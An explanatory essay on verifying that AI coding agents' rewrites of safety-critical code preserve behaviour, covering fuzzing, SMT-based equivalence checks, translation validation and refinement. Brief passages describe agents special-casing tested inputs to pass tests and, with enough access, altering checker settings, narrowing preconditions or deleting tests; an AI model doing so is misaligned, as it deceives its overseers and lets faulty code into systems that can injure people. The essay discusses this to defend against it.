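# Equivalence checking of AI-made changes to safety-critical code

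## Why a rewrite needs more than passing tests

Equivalence checking means establishing that two programs give the same observable results on every input they may receive. Compiler builders have used it to check the output of their compilers since the late 1990s. It can now also be used to check changes made by AI coding agents, which are systems where a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Agents rewrite code that already works, and at least one large automotive supplier has begun to try them on code whose failure can injure people.

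NASA's definition of safety-critical software includes software that contributes to a hazard or controls one, and also software that only detects a hazard, reports it or limits the damage. A routine that reads a pressure sensor and raises an alarm is therefore safety-critical, just like the routine that opens the valve.

An agent's work on existing code consists roughly of simplifying it, making it faster, restructuring it or translating it into another language. A *change* is one such rewrite, together with the code before and after it. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to open-source Java projects and found that 26.1% had refactoring (restructuring that should leave behaviour alone) as an explicit aim. The most frequent operations were renaming a variable and changing a variable's type. Renaming is almost always harmless,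 but a new type can alter how numbers round or when they overflow.

In safety-critical work, a developer has to review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes an assistant for automotive C and C++ that nine developers at the supplier AUMOVIO tried for two weeks on production projects. It writes functions, edits existing ones and checks code against rules modelled on the industry's standards. The checker matches patterns in the code's text, such as a pointer that is used without first being tested. Its builders left out every rule that would require reasoning about what the code computes, so a change can satisfy all the rules and still compute something different from the original.

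Rewriting has one advantage over writing new code. To prove a new program correct, someone must first write down what it should do, and such specifications are hard to write and often contain errors. For a rewrite, the old code can serve as the specification, as Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. Anyone can run it on any input and get its answer. But its faults also become part of the specification, so a change must reproduce the old code's bugs to pass. Owners of code that has been certified and in service for years usually want this.

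### What tests miss

Suppose a function returns the midpoint of two unsigned 32-bit integers, `low` and `high`, with the *precondition* (a limit on the inputs) that `low` never exceeds `high`. The old code computes `low + (high - low) / 2`. An agent told to simplify it writes `(low + high) / 2`, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. Both versions return 6 for 2 and 10, and they agree on any other pair of small numbers that a tester is likely to try. But if both inputs are 2,147,483,648, their sum is 2³², one more than the largest number 32 bits can hold. The sum wraps around to 0, so the new code returns 0, while the old code returns 2,147,483,648. That pair of inputs is a *counterexample*, a case where the old and new code differ.

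Testing every pair is impractical. There are about 2⁶³ pairs, so even at a billion a second the run would take nearly 300 years. Ye and colleagues cite Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence, and argue that this concern applies even more to agents, because an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by whatever means work, including treating the tested inputs specially. They also cite an audit of GPU programs that an optimization system's own test harness had accepted, which found correctness failures in 39.5% of them.

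### How often AI rewrites change behaviour

*Differential fuzzing* searches much more widely than a test suite. A program called a fuzzer generates thousands of inputs and runs both the old and the new code on each one. Any difference in output is a counterexample to equivalence. The old code's outputs serve as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them. Many fuzzers also record which branches each input reaches, then mutate the inputs that reached new branches to create more.

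Dristi and Dwyer (February 2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used differential fuzzing to measure how often language models break the code they rewrite. They asked six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) to rewrite 364 short Python programs from three public benchmarks, once to make each program faster and once to simplify it. Both prompts told the model to return the program unchanged if it could not rewrite it safely. They discarded results that failed to compile or timed out, which left 3,538 of 4,368. They then generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each whole program, and counted a refactoring as faulty at the first mismatch with the original.

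By that standard, 933 refactorings, 26% of those analysed, changed the program's behaviour. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Codestral the highest, at 35%. The rate was about 26% for both simplifying and optimizing, although simplifying usually calls for shallower edits. Dristi and Dwyer also ran each benchmark's own tests on the 933 faulty refactorings, and 202 passed all of them.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem (average) | Refactorings analysed | Changed behaviour | Of these, passed every test |
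|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 (22%) |

The last column hardly varies, although APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra tests mostly exercise the same paths through the code. Someone deciding whether to merge a change that has passed its tests needs a different ratio, the share of passing changes that are wrong. If every refactoring that survived the fuzzer also passed its tests, Dristi and Dwyer's counts imply that about 2,800 passed in all, and roughly one in fourteen of those was wrong.

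These figures do not transfer directly to current practice. The models are older, the programs are short exercises, and each model answered a single prompt without being able to run code, whereas an agent of 2026 compiles, tests and tries again. Newer studies use much harder tasks. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave six current agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 60 tasks that involved making code faster without changing its behaviour, and judged the results with checks the agents could not see. Depending on the model, 57% to 80% of submissions passed every check. The pass rate was 86.5% for optimization in the original language and 57.0% for rewrites into Rust or Go. Among the rewrites, it was lowest for packages, at 32.6%; these typically run to more than a thousand lines. Failures could be very narrow, as when one rewrite of a Python package for network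 addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions but broke some obscure rules about subnet masks.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) went further by searching for errors in submissions that had passed every test. Eight models made 520 attempts to move whole repositories to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Only 88 attempts completed the move and passed all the fixed checks, which average more than six thousand per repository. Six AI verifiers then had an hour each to find an input on which the old and new systems differed. They found one for 60 of the 88, in a median time of 17 minutes. One difference that a test author could easily have missed was in a library for YAML, a common format for configuration files. The original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a timestamp, but the translated version read such a timestamp as an ordinary string.

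The tasks differ too much for these results to show that models have failed to improve since GPT-4o, but current agents still produce changes that pass extensive tests and behave differently. Some of the damage is to parts of a program that matter particularly for safety. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 clean up 450 Java files. The remaining risks they list include altered assertions, the statements a program uses to check its own state.

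### Why fuzzing can refute but not prove

One mismatch is enough to reject a change, but agreement on every tested input is much weaker evidence in its favor. If the two versions disagree on a fraction *p* of inputs and the fuzzer draws *n* inputs independently, it misses every disagreement with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at 2,000, that probability is 99.8%. A control loop that calls the function a hundred times a second, on inputs of the same kind, would meet a disagreement eight or nine times a day. Recording which branches each input takes improves the odds when the fault has its own branch, but the midpoint function has no branches. Testing more inputs reduces the fraction on which a disagreement could go unnoticed, and only testing all of them reduces it to zero. That is feasible for a function of a single 32-bit number, whose 2³² possible inputs take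 about four seconds at a billion a second, but not for a function of two such numbers, like the midpoint.

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) also measures the gap between passing tests and equivalence, by trying an automated version of its method on pairs of programs that the benchmarks' own tests had already shown to differ. When the two programs were separately written solutions to one problem, the tool found a difference in 92% of the pairs, with a default budget of 1,000 inputs or 60 seconds. It missed the other 8% even though its inputs covered, on average across the experiments, 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and 99% in the Java ones. Every counterexample it reported was genuine, because the tool runs both programs before reporting one. Dristi and Dwyer write that agreement on the generated inputs "is not a formal proof".

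### What a proof requires

Covering every input requires reasoning about the code instead of running it. The usual tool is an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays true. It can check whether two expressions are equivalent by searching for values that make them differ, a method that *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes for formulas in general. For the midpoint function, the solver would search for values of `low` and `high`, with `low` no greater than `high`, that make the two expressions unequal. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the two expressions agree on all 2⁶³ pairs.

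Some questions are too hard for a solver to settle alone. For these, a person or an AI can write a proof and check it with a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq. The assistant's small kernel checks each step and rejects any that does not follow, so readers do not have to trust the writer's honesty or skill.

*Undefined behaviour* complicates the comparison between a rewrite and the original. The C standard gives no meaning to certain actions, such as dividing by zero or overflowing a signed integer, so a compiler may do anything when they occur. If the midpoint function had used signed integers, the agent's version would have had no defined result for large inputs. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) states that compiler optimizations must preserve behaviour wherever the original program is free of undefined behaviour. New code may therefore define a case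 that the original left undefined, but it may not make a defined case undefined.

Many checkers work on *LLVM IR*, the intermediate language that compilers such as Clang (for C and C++) and rustc (for Rust) translate source code into, so one tool can serve several languages. Alive2, the best-known of them, does translation validation. It checks one output of a compiler against its input, without proving the compiler itself correct. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, reports that running it over the roughly 22,000 files of LLVM's own test suite revealed 27 compiler bugs, even though every test passed. Many of the tests had checked only for a sign that an optimization had happened, such as a shift instruction in place of a division.

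A passed equivalence check is only as reliable as its *trusted base*, which consists of the solver or kernel, the translator that turns code into formulas, and the description of what each instruction does. Any of these could be wrong. For example, the LLVM IR manual was once vague about how a single instruction treats undefined values. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler used several of them.

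A checker can return three verdicts. *Proved* means the new code is an acceptable replacement on every input the precondition allows, given the trusted base and any limit the tool sets on loops. *Refuted* comes with a counterexample, which a developer can normally confirm by running both versions. *Unknown* means the tool ran out of time or met a feature it does not support. Slides from a technical talk on Alive2 (LLVM, 2022) list nearly the same outcomes: correct, not correct with an example, or a timeout. Unless tests and fuzzers cover every input, they can return only *refuted* or *unknown*, so a change that passes its whole test suite is still *unknown*.

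Solvers time out often enough to matter. Lopes and Regehr name floating-point operations, division of wide integers and complicated uses of memory as common causes, and control software is full of floating-point arithmetic.

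## Checking each change or checking the AI

A team that lets an agent rewrite safety-critical code can try to establish that the agent is reliable, or it can check every change regardless of the agent's reliability. A middle option is to have the agent write a *rewriting rule*, such as "replace division by 8 with a right shift by 3", which an ordinary program then applies wherever it fits. The team verifies the rule once, however often the program applies it.

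| What the team verifies | What success guarantees | Main cost | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | At best, a low rate of wrong changes on code like the code in the sample | A very large sample of changes, all known to be right or wrong | Start again |
| A rewriting rule | Every correct application preserves behaviour | One proof per rule, and a trustworthy program to apply it | Old rules stay valid |
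| A single change | This change preserves behaviour on every allowed input | One check per change, sometimes without a verdict | Past and future checks are unaffected |

A proof about a change concerns only the old and new code, so it holds no matter who or what wrote the new code, and compiler builders rely on this.

### Why the translator need not be reliable

Leroy states the argument precisely in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, where S ≈ C means that the compiled code C preserves the behaviour of the source program S. This can mean that the two behave identically, but more often it means *refinement*, the weaker condition that C does only what S permits. Compilers for the C language need refinement because the language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression.

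A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that, for all S and C, if the compiler turns S into C, then S ≈ C. A *verified validator* comes with a proof that, for all S and C, if the validator accepts the pair, then S ≈ C. If a verified validator checks every output of an unverified compiler, and rejected outputs are discarded, the combination meets the definition of a verified compiler. Leroy concludes that its guarantee is just as strong.

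This argument doesn't depend on how the compiler works. Leroy models the compiler as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, but the validator checks only S and C, so the argument also holds for a translator whose output varies from run to run. An AI agent can therefore take the compiler's place.

The argument requires a validator that has been proved correct. An unproved one adds confidence but doesn't give the full guarantee. The argument also doesn't establish how often the validator will accept correct changes, which has to be measured. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so even a correct validator must reject some correct translations. Leroy remarks that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, though it is useless, and the same is true of a checker that rejects every change.

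### What compiler builders checked

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the idea of checking each run of a translator. They preferred this to proving a compiler correct because even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the compiler's design. They worked on a European project for safety-critical embedded systems. The project's code generator translated programs from SIGNAL, a language for control software, into C.

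The worked example is a SIGNAL program that reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and then reads the next. The generated C code does this in an endless loop. The method picks one point in the loop at which the C variables should match the SIGNAL variables. It then proves that the two programs start in agreement and that no step of the C program can break it. By induction, the C program never does anything the SIGNAL program does not allow. A program called the analyzer searches for this proof, and a second program, simple enough to inspect by eye, rechecks it.

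The hard part is finding which variables correspond and which facts about the loop the induction needs. Pnueli and his co-authors write that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary pairs of programs. Their algorithm succeeded because the code generator always produced a loop with the same stages in the same order, from reading inputs to saving values for the next round. They expected each translator to need its own validator. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, describes the fully automatic tool that the project produced.

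*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for the GNU C compiler (GCC), which was not designed for validation. The validator compared GCC's intermediate code before and after each optimization pass and inferred how the two versions corresponded from the code alone. Like Alive2, it needed no hints from the compiler. Necula ran it while GCC compiled its own source code (about 5,900 functions) and the Linux kernel (about 2,600). Building the validator took about as much effort as writing one compiler pass, far less than proving GCC correct would have taken.

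The validator's weak point was false alarms. On the GCC build, it could not prove 0.01% of the conditions for instruction scheduling, which only reorders instructions. It failed on 3.5% for common subexpression elimination, which computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result, and on 3.2% for loop optimizations. A single pass typically produced about 1.6 million conditions, so a few percent means tens of thousands left unproved, and Necula notes that a person must investigate each alarm. In a program only 100 lines long, the validator caught a known loop-unrolling bug but also raised three false alarms.

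A translation is easier to check when the translator also supplies evidence that it is correct. In *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, Rinard and Marinov proposed a compiler that supplies a proof with every transformation, for a simple checker to verify. In their example, the compiler replaces a write through the pointer `p` with a direct write to the variable `g`. The proof establishes that `p` always points to `g` at that line, and that the original and transformed programs finish with the same value in `g`. The paper presents a design and its logic, but no implementation.

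Rinard and Marinov's predictions about credible compilation fit AI agents rather well. They thought that production compilers already made very few errors, and that the real problem was the years of work needed to make them that reliable. A checker would expose a faulty translation immediately, so developers could release less reliable compilers much sooner. They could also accept components from strangers, because credible compilation "eliminates the need for developers to trust each other".

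Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Crellvm*, built such a system for the LLVM compiler framework. They could not follow the route of proving the compiler, because that would have meant rewriting LLVM in the language of a proof assistant. Instead they added code to four optimization passes, covering two of them largely and two in part, so that each translation came with a proof. They also proved the proof checker itself correct. Compiling 5.3 million lines of C produced 2.2 million translations:

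- The checker accepted 74%.
- Another 26% used features that the system did not support, mostly instructions that operate on several numbers at once.
- The remaining 463 failed, and the cause every time was a bug in LLVM.

The project found four new bugs, each of which had been in LLVM for seven or eight years. Testing had missed them partly because a wrong step in the middle of compilation often does no visible harm in the final program. Kang and colleagues also moved the system to a newer LLVM, leaving out one of the four passes. The move took two days, plus five days of one person's time to repair a gap in the generated proofs. That is fairly little work for a new version of the translator, but the approach requires access to the compiler's source code.

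### The compiler that has a proof

The developers of CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy describes, instead used the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) to prove that its translation is correct for every source program. The version in Leroy's paper took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% were the correctness proof and 14% the compiler's algorithms. They did this because formal methods are used on safety-critical source code, and a compiler error could mean that what was proved about the source code doesn't hold for the compiled program.

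A team that had reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers spent about six CPU-years trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. CompCert's manual quotes the team as saying that, as of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no such errors. About 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, but these do not cover the assembler, the linker, execution time or memory use. CompCert also gives up some speed. It performs no loop optimizations, and its output runs about 10% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level.

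Even here, the developers left one important step unproved, and the compiler checks its result on every run. This step, *register allocation*, assigns a program's many variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables in use at the same time must not share a register, so the task is a form of graph colouring, in which neighbouring points need different colours. Finding a good colouring is hard, and the method CompCert uses is difficult to prove correct, but a finished colouring can be checked simply by comparing the colours of each pair of neighbours. Leroy therefore wrote the search as ordinary code, proved the checker correct, and made compilation stop if the check fails.

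CompCert's (2025) list of passes for version 3.16 still marks register allocation as validated after the fact. Chamois CompCert, a fork of the compiler, goes further, and its documentation, *The CompCert verified compiler*, lists a set of unproved optimizers whose output a validator checks. So people who had an algorithm and the skill to prove it correct have still chosen to check its results where that took less work.

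### The binary of a verified kernel

seL4 is a small operating system kernel of about 9,500 lines of C. An earlier project had proved, in more than 200,000 lines, that the C code meets its specification. But a processor runs the compiled binary, and the compiler could have introduced errors. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, published in 2013, closed this gap by proving that the binary refines the C code.

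Researchers working on the seL4 kernel had compiled it with CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's formal definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where kernel code deliberately violates the C standard, and the two proofs use incompatible logics. So they compiled the kernel with an unmodified GCC and checked the output. They translated both the C code and the binary into a common form and used SMT solvers to compare them.

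| | GCC, optimization level 1 | GCC, optimization level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function pairs compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 (90%) | 145 (64%) |
| Proof attempted but not found | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted | 26 | 62 |
| Time | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Most of the functions the study did not attempt contain hardware operations, which the original seL4 proof had also left out. The 18 failures at level 2 are more relevant to agents. Most occurred because the compiler had restructured a loop so much that the tool could not find any point where the two versions matched. The study found no compiler bugs.

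Sewell and colleagues also adapted their own work to the checker. Choosing level 1 over level 2 makes the kernel's system calls 15–20% slower. They changed some data types in the kernel so that the compiler had no choice in how to lay out memory, and rewrote a function that had overwhelmed the solvers. They changed GCC versions a few times, and each time had to adjust the part of the tool that works out how the binary uses the stack. A team using agents can adapt its work in similar ways, for instance by asking for several small changes instead of one large one.

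Sewell's 2017 thesis reports that the approach handles many complex transformations without special treatment for each one. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists a later version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### Proving a rule once

A rewriting rule needs one proof for all its uses. For example, replacing division by 8 with a right shift by three places is correct for unsigned integers but not for signed ones, because −1 divided by 8 is 0 in C, while shifting −1 right by three places gives −1 on most compilers. The rule therefore needs a precondition that the number is not negative, and the program that applies the rule must check the precondition each time.

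Compiler builders verify rules of this kind with Alive, a small language for describing local optimizations. As Kang and colleagues explain, Alive either proves a rule automatically or returns a counterexample. For small local rewrites, they consider Alive a better choice than their own system, which required them to write almost two lines of proof-generating code for each line of the optimizer. But Alive cannot express loops, and it is hard to be sure that a complicated optimizer written by hand in C++ matches its Alive description. A team can avoid the second problem by having a program apply the verified rule directly, without a separate implementation.

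Plausible rules can be false, whoever writes them. Crellvm's checker relied on 221 inference rules, of which Kang and colleagues formally proved nine. While proving rules, they found an unsound one. It relied on the assumption that evaluating a constant expression never causes an error, but a constant expression may divide by zero. They had copied the assumption from LLVM, which had the same bug.

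Rules suit an agent's more repetitive work, such as replacing an outdated function call in hundreds of files. The compiler optimizations that agents write, the subject of *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, are also rules. Existing rules and their proofs stay valid when the vendor updates the model. But much of an agent's work is specific to one place in the code. When an agent reorganizes a single module, a rule describing the edit would apply only there, and proving it would be no easier than checking the change.

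### How far the compiler analogy holds

Given enough time, a conventional compiler can be proved correct, because it contains an algorithm whose structure a proof can follow. To show that CompCert translates `a + b` correctly, its developers assume that it translates `a` and `b` correctly and then reason about the addition. A language model contains no such algorithm. It computes its output through arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, and no identifiable part of that arithmetic is the rule for translating addition. Compiler builders could choose between proving the compiler correct and checking its output, but with AI agents, only checking the output can yield a proof.

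Agents also make more mistakes than compilers, which makes each check more valuable. About one in 3,500 of the Crellvm translations that the checker supported failed. In Dristi and Dwyer's counts, which cover older models on short exercises, roughly one in fourteen refactorings that passed their tests were still wrong. Fixing a compiler bug also removes all the failures it caused, and two closely related bugs caused 295 of the Crellvm failures. An agent's mistake usually doesn't come from a single line of code that a developer could correct.

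The analogy with compilers is weakest on how many changes a checker can settle. Every project described here depended on the translator being predictable. Pnueli and his co-authors knew the exact shape of the generated loop. Necula compared the code after each pass, so the two versions differed by only one kind of optimization. Crellvm requires the old and new programs to line up instruction by instruction, which excludes loop unrolling. An agent, by contrast, may rename variables, merge two loops and replace a data structure in a single commit. The compiler projects are good evidence that a passed check deserves trust regardless of what produced the code. However, their success rates of 64% to 90% don't predict the rates for agents, and checks of large restructurings will probably succeed less often.

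### Measuring the AI instead

A team without a proof about the model can still estimate how often the model errs. Suppose the model gets a fraction *p* of its changes wrong, each independently of the others. The probability that *n* changes are all correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for fuzzing. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is close to e⁻³, or about 5%. So if a team examines *n* changes and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*.

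Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 changes without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. The agent must also be considerably better than the bound to have a reasonable chance of passing. An agent with a true error rate of about 1 in 43,000 has an even chance of making 30,000 correct changes in a row.

Someone also has to establish that each change in the sample is correct. Passing tests is not enough, for the reasons given earlier, so each change needs an equivalence check or an exceptionally careful review, which is most of the work the team hoped to avoid.

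The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An agent that misunderstands how a library rounds numbers is likely to repeat the mistake wherever the library appears, and a sample that excludes that library will not reveal it. The bound holds only for the kind of code in the sample and the model that made the changes. At 50 changes a day, 30,000 changes take 600 days, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. Even a valid bound of 1 in 10,000 would allow one wrong change every 200 days at that pace, without identifying which one.

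Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but the methods are far from being applicable to a coding agent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether slight changes to the pixels of a given image can change the label that the network assigns. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

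The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Most of the contest's networks are much smaller. Those in a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance have about 13,000 parameters, and one that classifies sentences has about 4,000. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks compute with rounded numbers.

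The main obstacle to verifying the AI itself is stating the property to be proved, and faster tools would not remove it. For an image classifier, the property can be a condition on the network's input and output numbers, such as that the label stays the same if the pixels change by no more than a given amount. Requiring a model's rewrite of any code to behave identically to the original is a condition on the meaning of two programs. Stating it would take a formal definition of program equivalence, and proving it would mean covering every possible prompt. A team that has such a definition can instead apply it to the single change under review, which is a far smaller problem.

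### Why evidence about the AI still matters

Checking every change takes processor time that a proof about the translator would save. CompCert's developers prove a pass once, and its users then compile as often as they like. In the Crellvm experiment, the four LLVM passes took about four minutes of processor time, while checking the proofs took 49 hours and writing and reading the files took another 73. Spread over 96 processor threads, the run finished in about three hours, which is acceptable for an occasional test of a compiler but slow for everyday use.

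A check may also end without an answer. Crellvm could not handle a quarter of its translations, and more than a third of the seL4 functions remained unproved at the higher optimization level. When this happens with an agent's change, people have to judge the change by other means, and the agent's record on similar code helps them decide how closely to look. The record also affects whether the agent is worth using. If a checker refutes half of an agent's changes, the accepted half are as safe as any other accepted changes, but the team has to run an average of two checks for each change it accepts.

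Unlike a compiler, an agent also runs commands, installs packages, edits build scripts and can delete tests. A proof that a new function matches the old one does not cover these actions. An agent with enough access could alter the checker's settings, or narrow the precondition until a faulty change passes. Rinard and Marinov's scheme works with an untrustworthy translator only because someone else runs the proof checker. A team using agents has to prevent them from changing the checker or its settings. It also needs evidence of how an agent behaves, from monitoring and trials in a closed environment, before deciding what else the agent may access.

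## Posing the question to a solver

A solver can compare two versions of a program only after someone has stated which results must match, and for which inputs. This takes a few minutes for a small function. But the statement determines what a passed check proves, so a person should write or at least approve it, even when an agent wrote the code.

### Choosing what must stay the same

Functions that are mathematically equivalent can behave differently on a real machine. *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs* (Ciobâcă, Lucanu and Buruiană, 2020) compares two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. The first calls itself once for each number and adds as the calls return, so it needs more stack memory as *n* grows. The second passes a running total to each call, which lets the compiler reuse the same stack space. On a Windows laptop, the first function overflowed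 its stack once *n* reached 43,340, and the second never did. The paper's method proves the functions equivalent if the stack is unlimited, and the proof correctly fails if the stack is limited.

An *observable* is anything that a check compares. For most functions, the observables are the return value, the memory that other code can read afterwards, and output events such as commands sent to a valve. Local variables are not observable, so an agent may rename or remove them. Most checks also leave out stack use and running time, so passing one gives no information about either, although both can matter a great deal on a small embedded processor.

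In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin let the user choose which expressions to compare. Their prototype for C takes a list of pairs, each naming an expression at some point in the old program and its counterpart in the new one. The two expressions must take the same sequence of values for all inputs. Listing only the outputs gives ordinary equivalence, while adding internal variables helps locate the cause of a difference.

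The check also needs a rule for programs that never finish. The usual relations are these:

| Relation | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Partial equivalence | Same results on every input for which both versions terminate | New code that hangs where the old code finished |
| Mutual termination | Both versions terminate on exactly the same inputs | Different results |
| Full equivalence | Partial equivalence and mutual termination | Changes in anything not observed, such as speed |
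| Refinement | Every behaviour of the new code is one that the old code permitted | Any behaviour where the old code's was undefined |
| Equivalence under a precondition | Full equivalence on inputs that meet a stated condition | Any behaviour on other inputs |

The definition of mutual termination comes from Elenbogen, Katz and Strichman, in *Proving mutual termination*. Mutual termination matters because partial equivalence only compares outputs on inputs where both programs finish, so a program that never terminates is partially equivalent to every other program. Suppose one change replaces `return 1` with an endless loop, and the next replaces the loop with `return 2`. Each change preserves partial equivalence, but the final program returns 2 instead of 1. Ciobâcă and colleagues note that partial equivalence is not transitive for this reason, so a team that checks an agent's changes one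 at a time cannot rely on it alone.

Control software poses a further difficulty because its main loop is supposed to run forever. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) therefore gives a separate proof rule for *reactive* programs, which keep reading inputs and producing outputs. It is often enough to prove that a single pass through the loop keeps the two versions in agreement and extend the result by induction, as Pnueli and his co-authors did for SIGNAL programs.

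### Refinement

Equivalence is too strict when the old code has undefined behaviour, because there is then no definite result for the new code to match. LLVM IR has two kinds of undefined behaviour. Some actions, such as dividing by zero, are immediately undefined, and anything may happen afterwards. Others produce a *poison* value, a meaningless result that spreads to whatever the program calculates from it but does no harm until the program depends on it, for instance by branching on it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three conditions, which must hold for every input:

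- If the old code has immediate undefined behaviour, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns poison, the new code may return anything, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

Lopes and Regehr illustrate the direction of refinement with two functions. The first divides `x` by `y`, and the second does the same but returns 8888 if `y` is zero. The second refines the first, which has no defined result for zero, but the first does not refine the second, because the defined result of 8888 would be lost. An agent's change therefore passes the check if it adds a guard against division by zero and fails if it removes one. The check accepts any return value in an added guard, so a person still has to decide whether 8888 is safe.

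Refinement *composes*, meaning that if version B does only what version A permits, and version C only what B permits, then C does only what A permits. Berger, Briles and colleagues call this a key property in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (2025), because it makes a compiler correct whenever each of its steps is a refinement. A team can likewise ask an agent to split a large rewrite into ten commits, then check each commit to draw a conclusion about the whole rewrite. If the steps have preconditions, the conclusion covers only inputs that satisfy all of them.

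The property also holds across functions. Lopes and colleagues define refinement so that a function whose inputs are refined produces refined outputs. Alive2 can therefore check functions one by one, and if they all pass, the whole program passes.

### A translation that wrote to the wrong memory

A bug in LLVM shows why memory has to be among the observables. Berger and colleagues built arm-tv, a tool that compares LLVM IR with the ARM machine code LLVM generates from it. One of the 45 bugs it has found involved a short piece of code that loads 16 bytes from memory, replaces the byte at position `idx`, and writes all 16 bytes back.

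According to LLVM's manual, replacing a byte at a position past the end of a vector produces poison. With an `idx` of 20, the original code therefore fills the vector's 16 bytes with a useless value and changes nothing else. LLVM had turned the sequence into a single instruction that writes the new byte at the starting address plus `idx`. The result is the same for positions 0 to 15, but for position 20 the instruction overwrites a byte outside the vector, which may belong to another variable. Berger and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled the index might be able to exploit this.

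LLVM's developers fixed the bug by keeping only the lowest four bits of `idx`, so position 20 becomes position 4. The result is still useless, but nothing outside the vector is affected, so the new translation is a valid refinement.

The code returns nothing, so a check that compared only return values would have passed the faulty version. A test would have needed an out-of-range index and a way to detect the damage elsewhere in memory. arm-tv also found a closely related bug that was even harder to detect by testing, because the stray instruction only read from the wrong address. In C, an out-of-range write is usually already undefined in the old code, so a refinement check would accept new code that behaves worse. That risk needs separate treatment.

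### Building the query

For code without loops, turning the question into a formula is mechanical.

**Each variable gets one value.** A program can change the value of `x`, but in a formula `x` has only one value. The translator therefore gives the variable a new name at each assignment. The statement `if (x > 4095) x = 4095;` becomes x₁ = ite(x₀ > 4095, 4095, x₀), where *ite* means "if-then-else", so x₁ is 4095 if x₀ exceeds 4095 and x₀ otherwise. One equation now contains both branches, so the solver covers every path at once. LLVM IR already has this single-assignment form.

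**Machine integers are best modeled as bit vectors.** A *bit vector* is a fixed-length row of bits whose arithmetic wraps around as a processor's does. If the formula used ordinary integers, the solver would find `(a + b)/2` and `a + (b − a)/2` equivalent, apart from rounding, even though `a + b` can overflow on a real machine. Floating-point numbers have their own theory, which follows IEEE 754. In it, `x + 0.0` is not always `x`, because adding positive zero to negative zero gives positive zero.

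Solvers commonly decide a bit-vector formula by turning each operation into a circuit of logic gates and searching for bits that satisfy the formula. Addition needs only a small circuit, but multiplication and division need large ones. Liao and colleagues tried to prove with Alive2 that dividing `x` by `y`, rounding down and multiplying by `y` again never gives more than `x`. This is obviously true, but Alive2 had not proved it for 32-bit numbers after two hours.

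**Arrays can model memory.** A write produces a new array that differs from the old one only at the written address, and a read looks up an address in the latest array. This handles *aliasing*, where two pointers refer to the same place. Suppose a function writes 1 through `p`, writes 2 through `q` and returns what `p` points to. An agent might simplify the last step to `return 1`. The solver refutes the change by finding a case where `p` and `q` hold the same address, so the original function returns 2.

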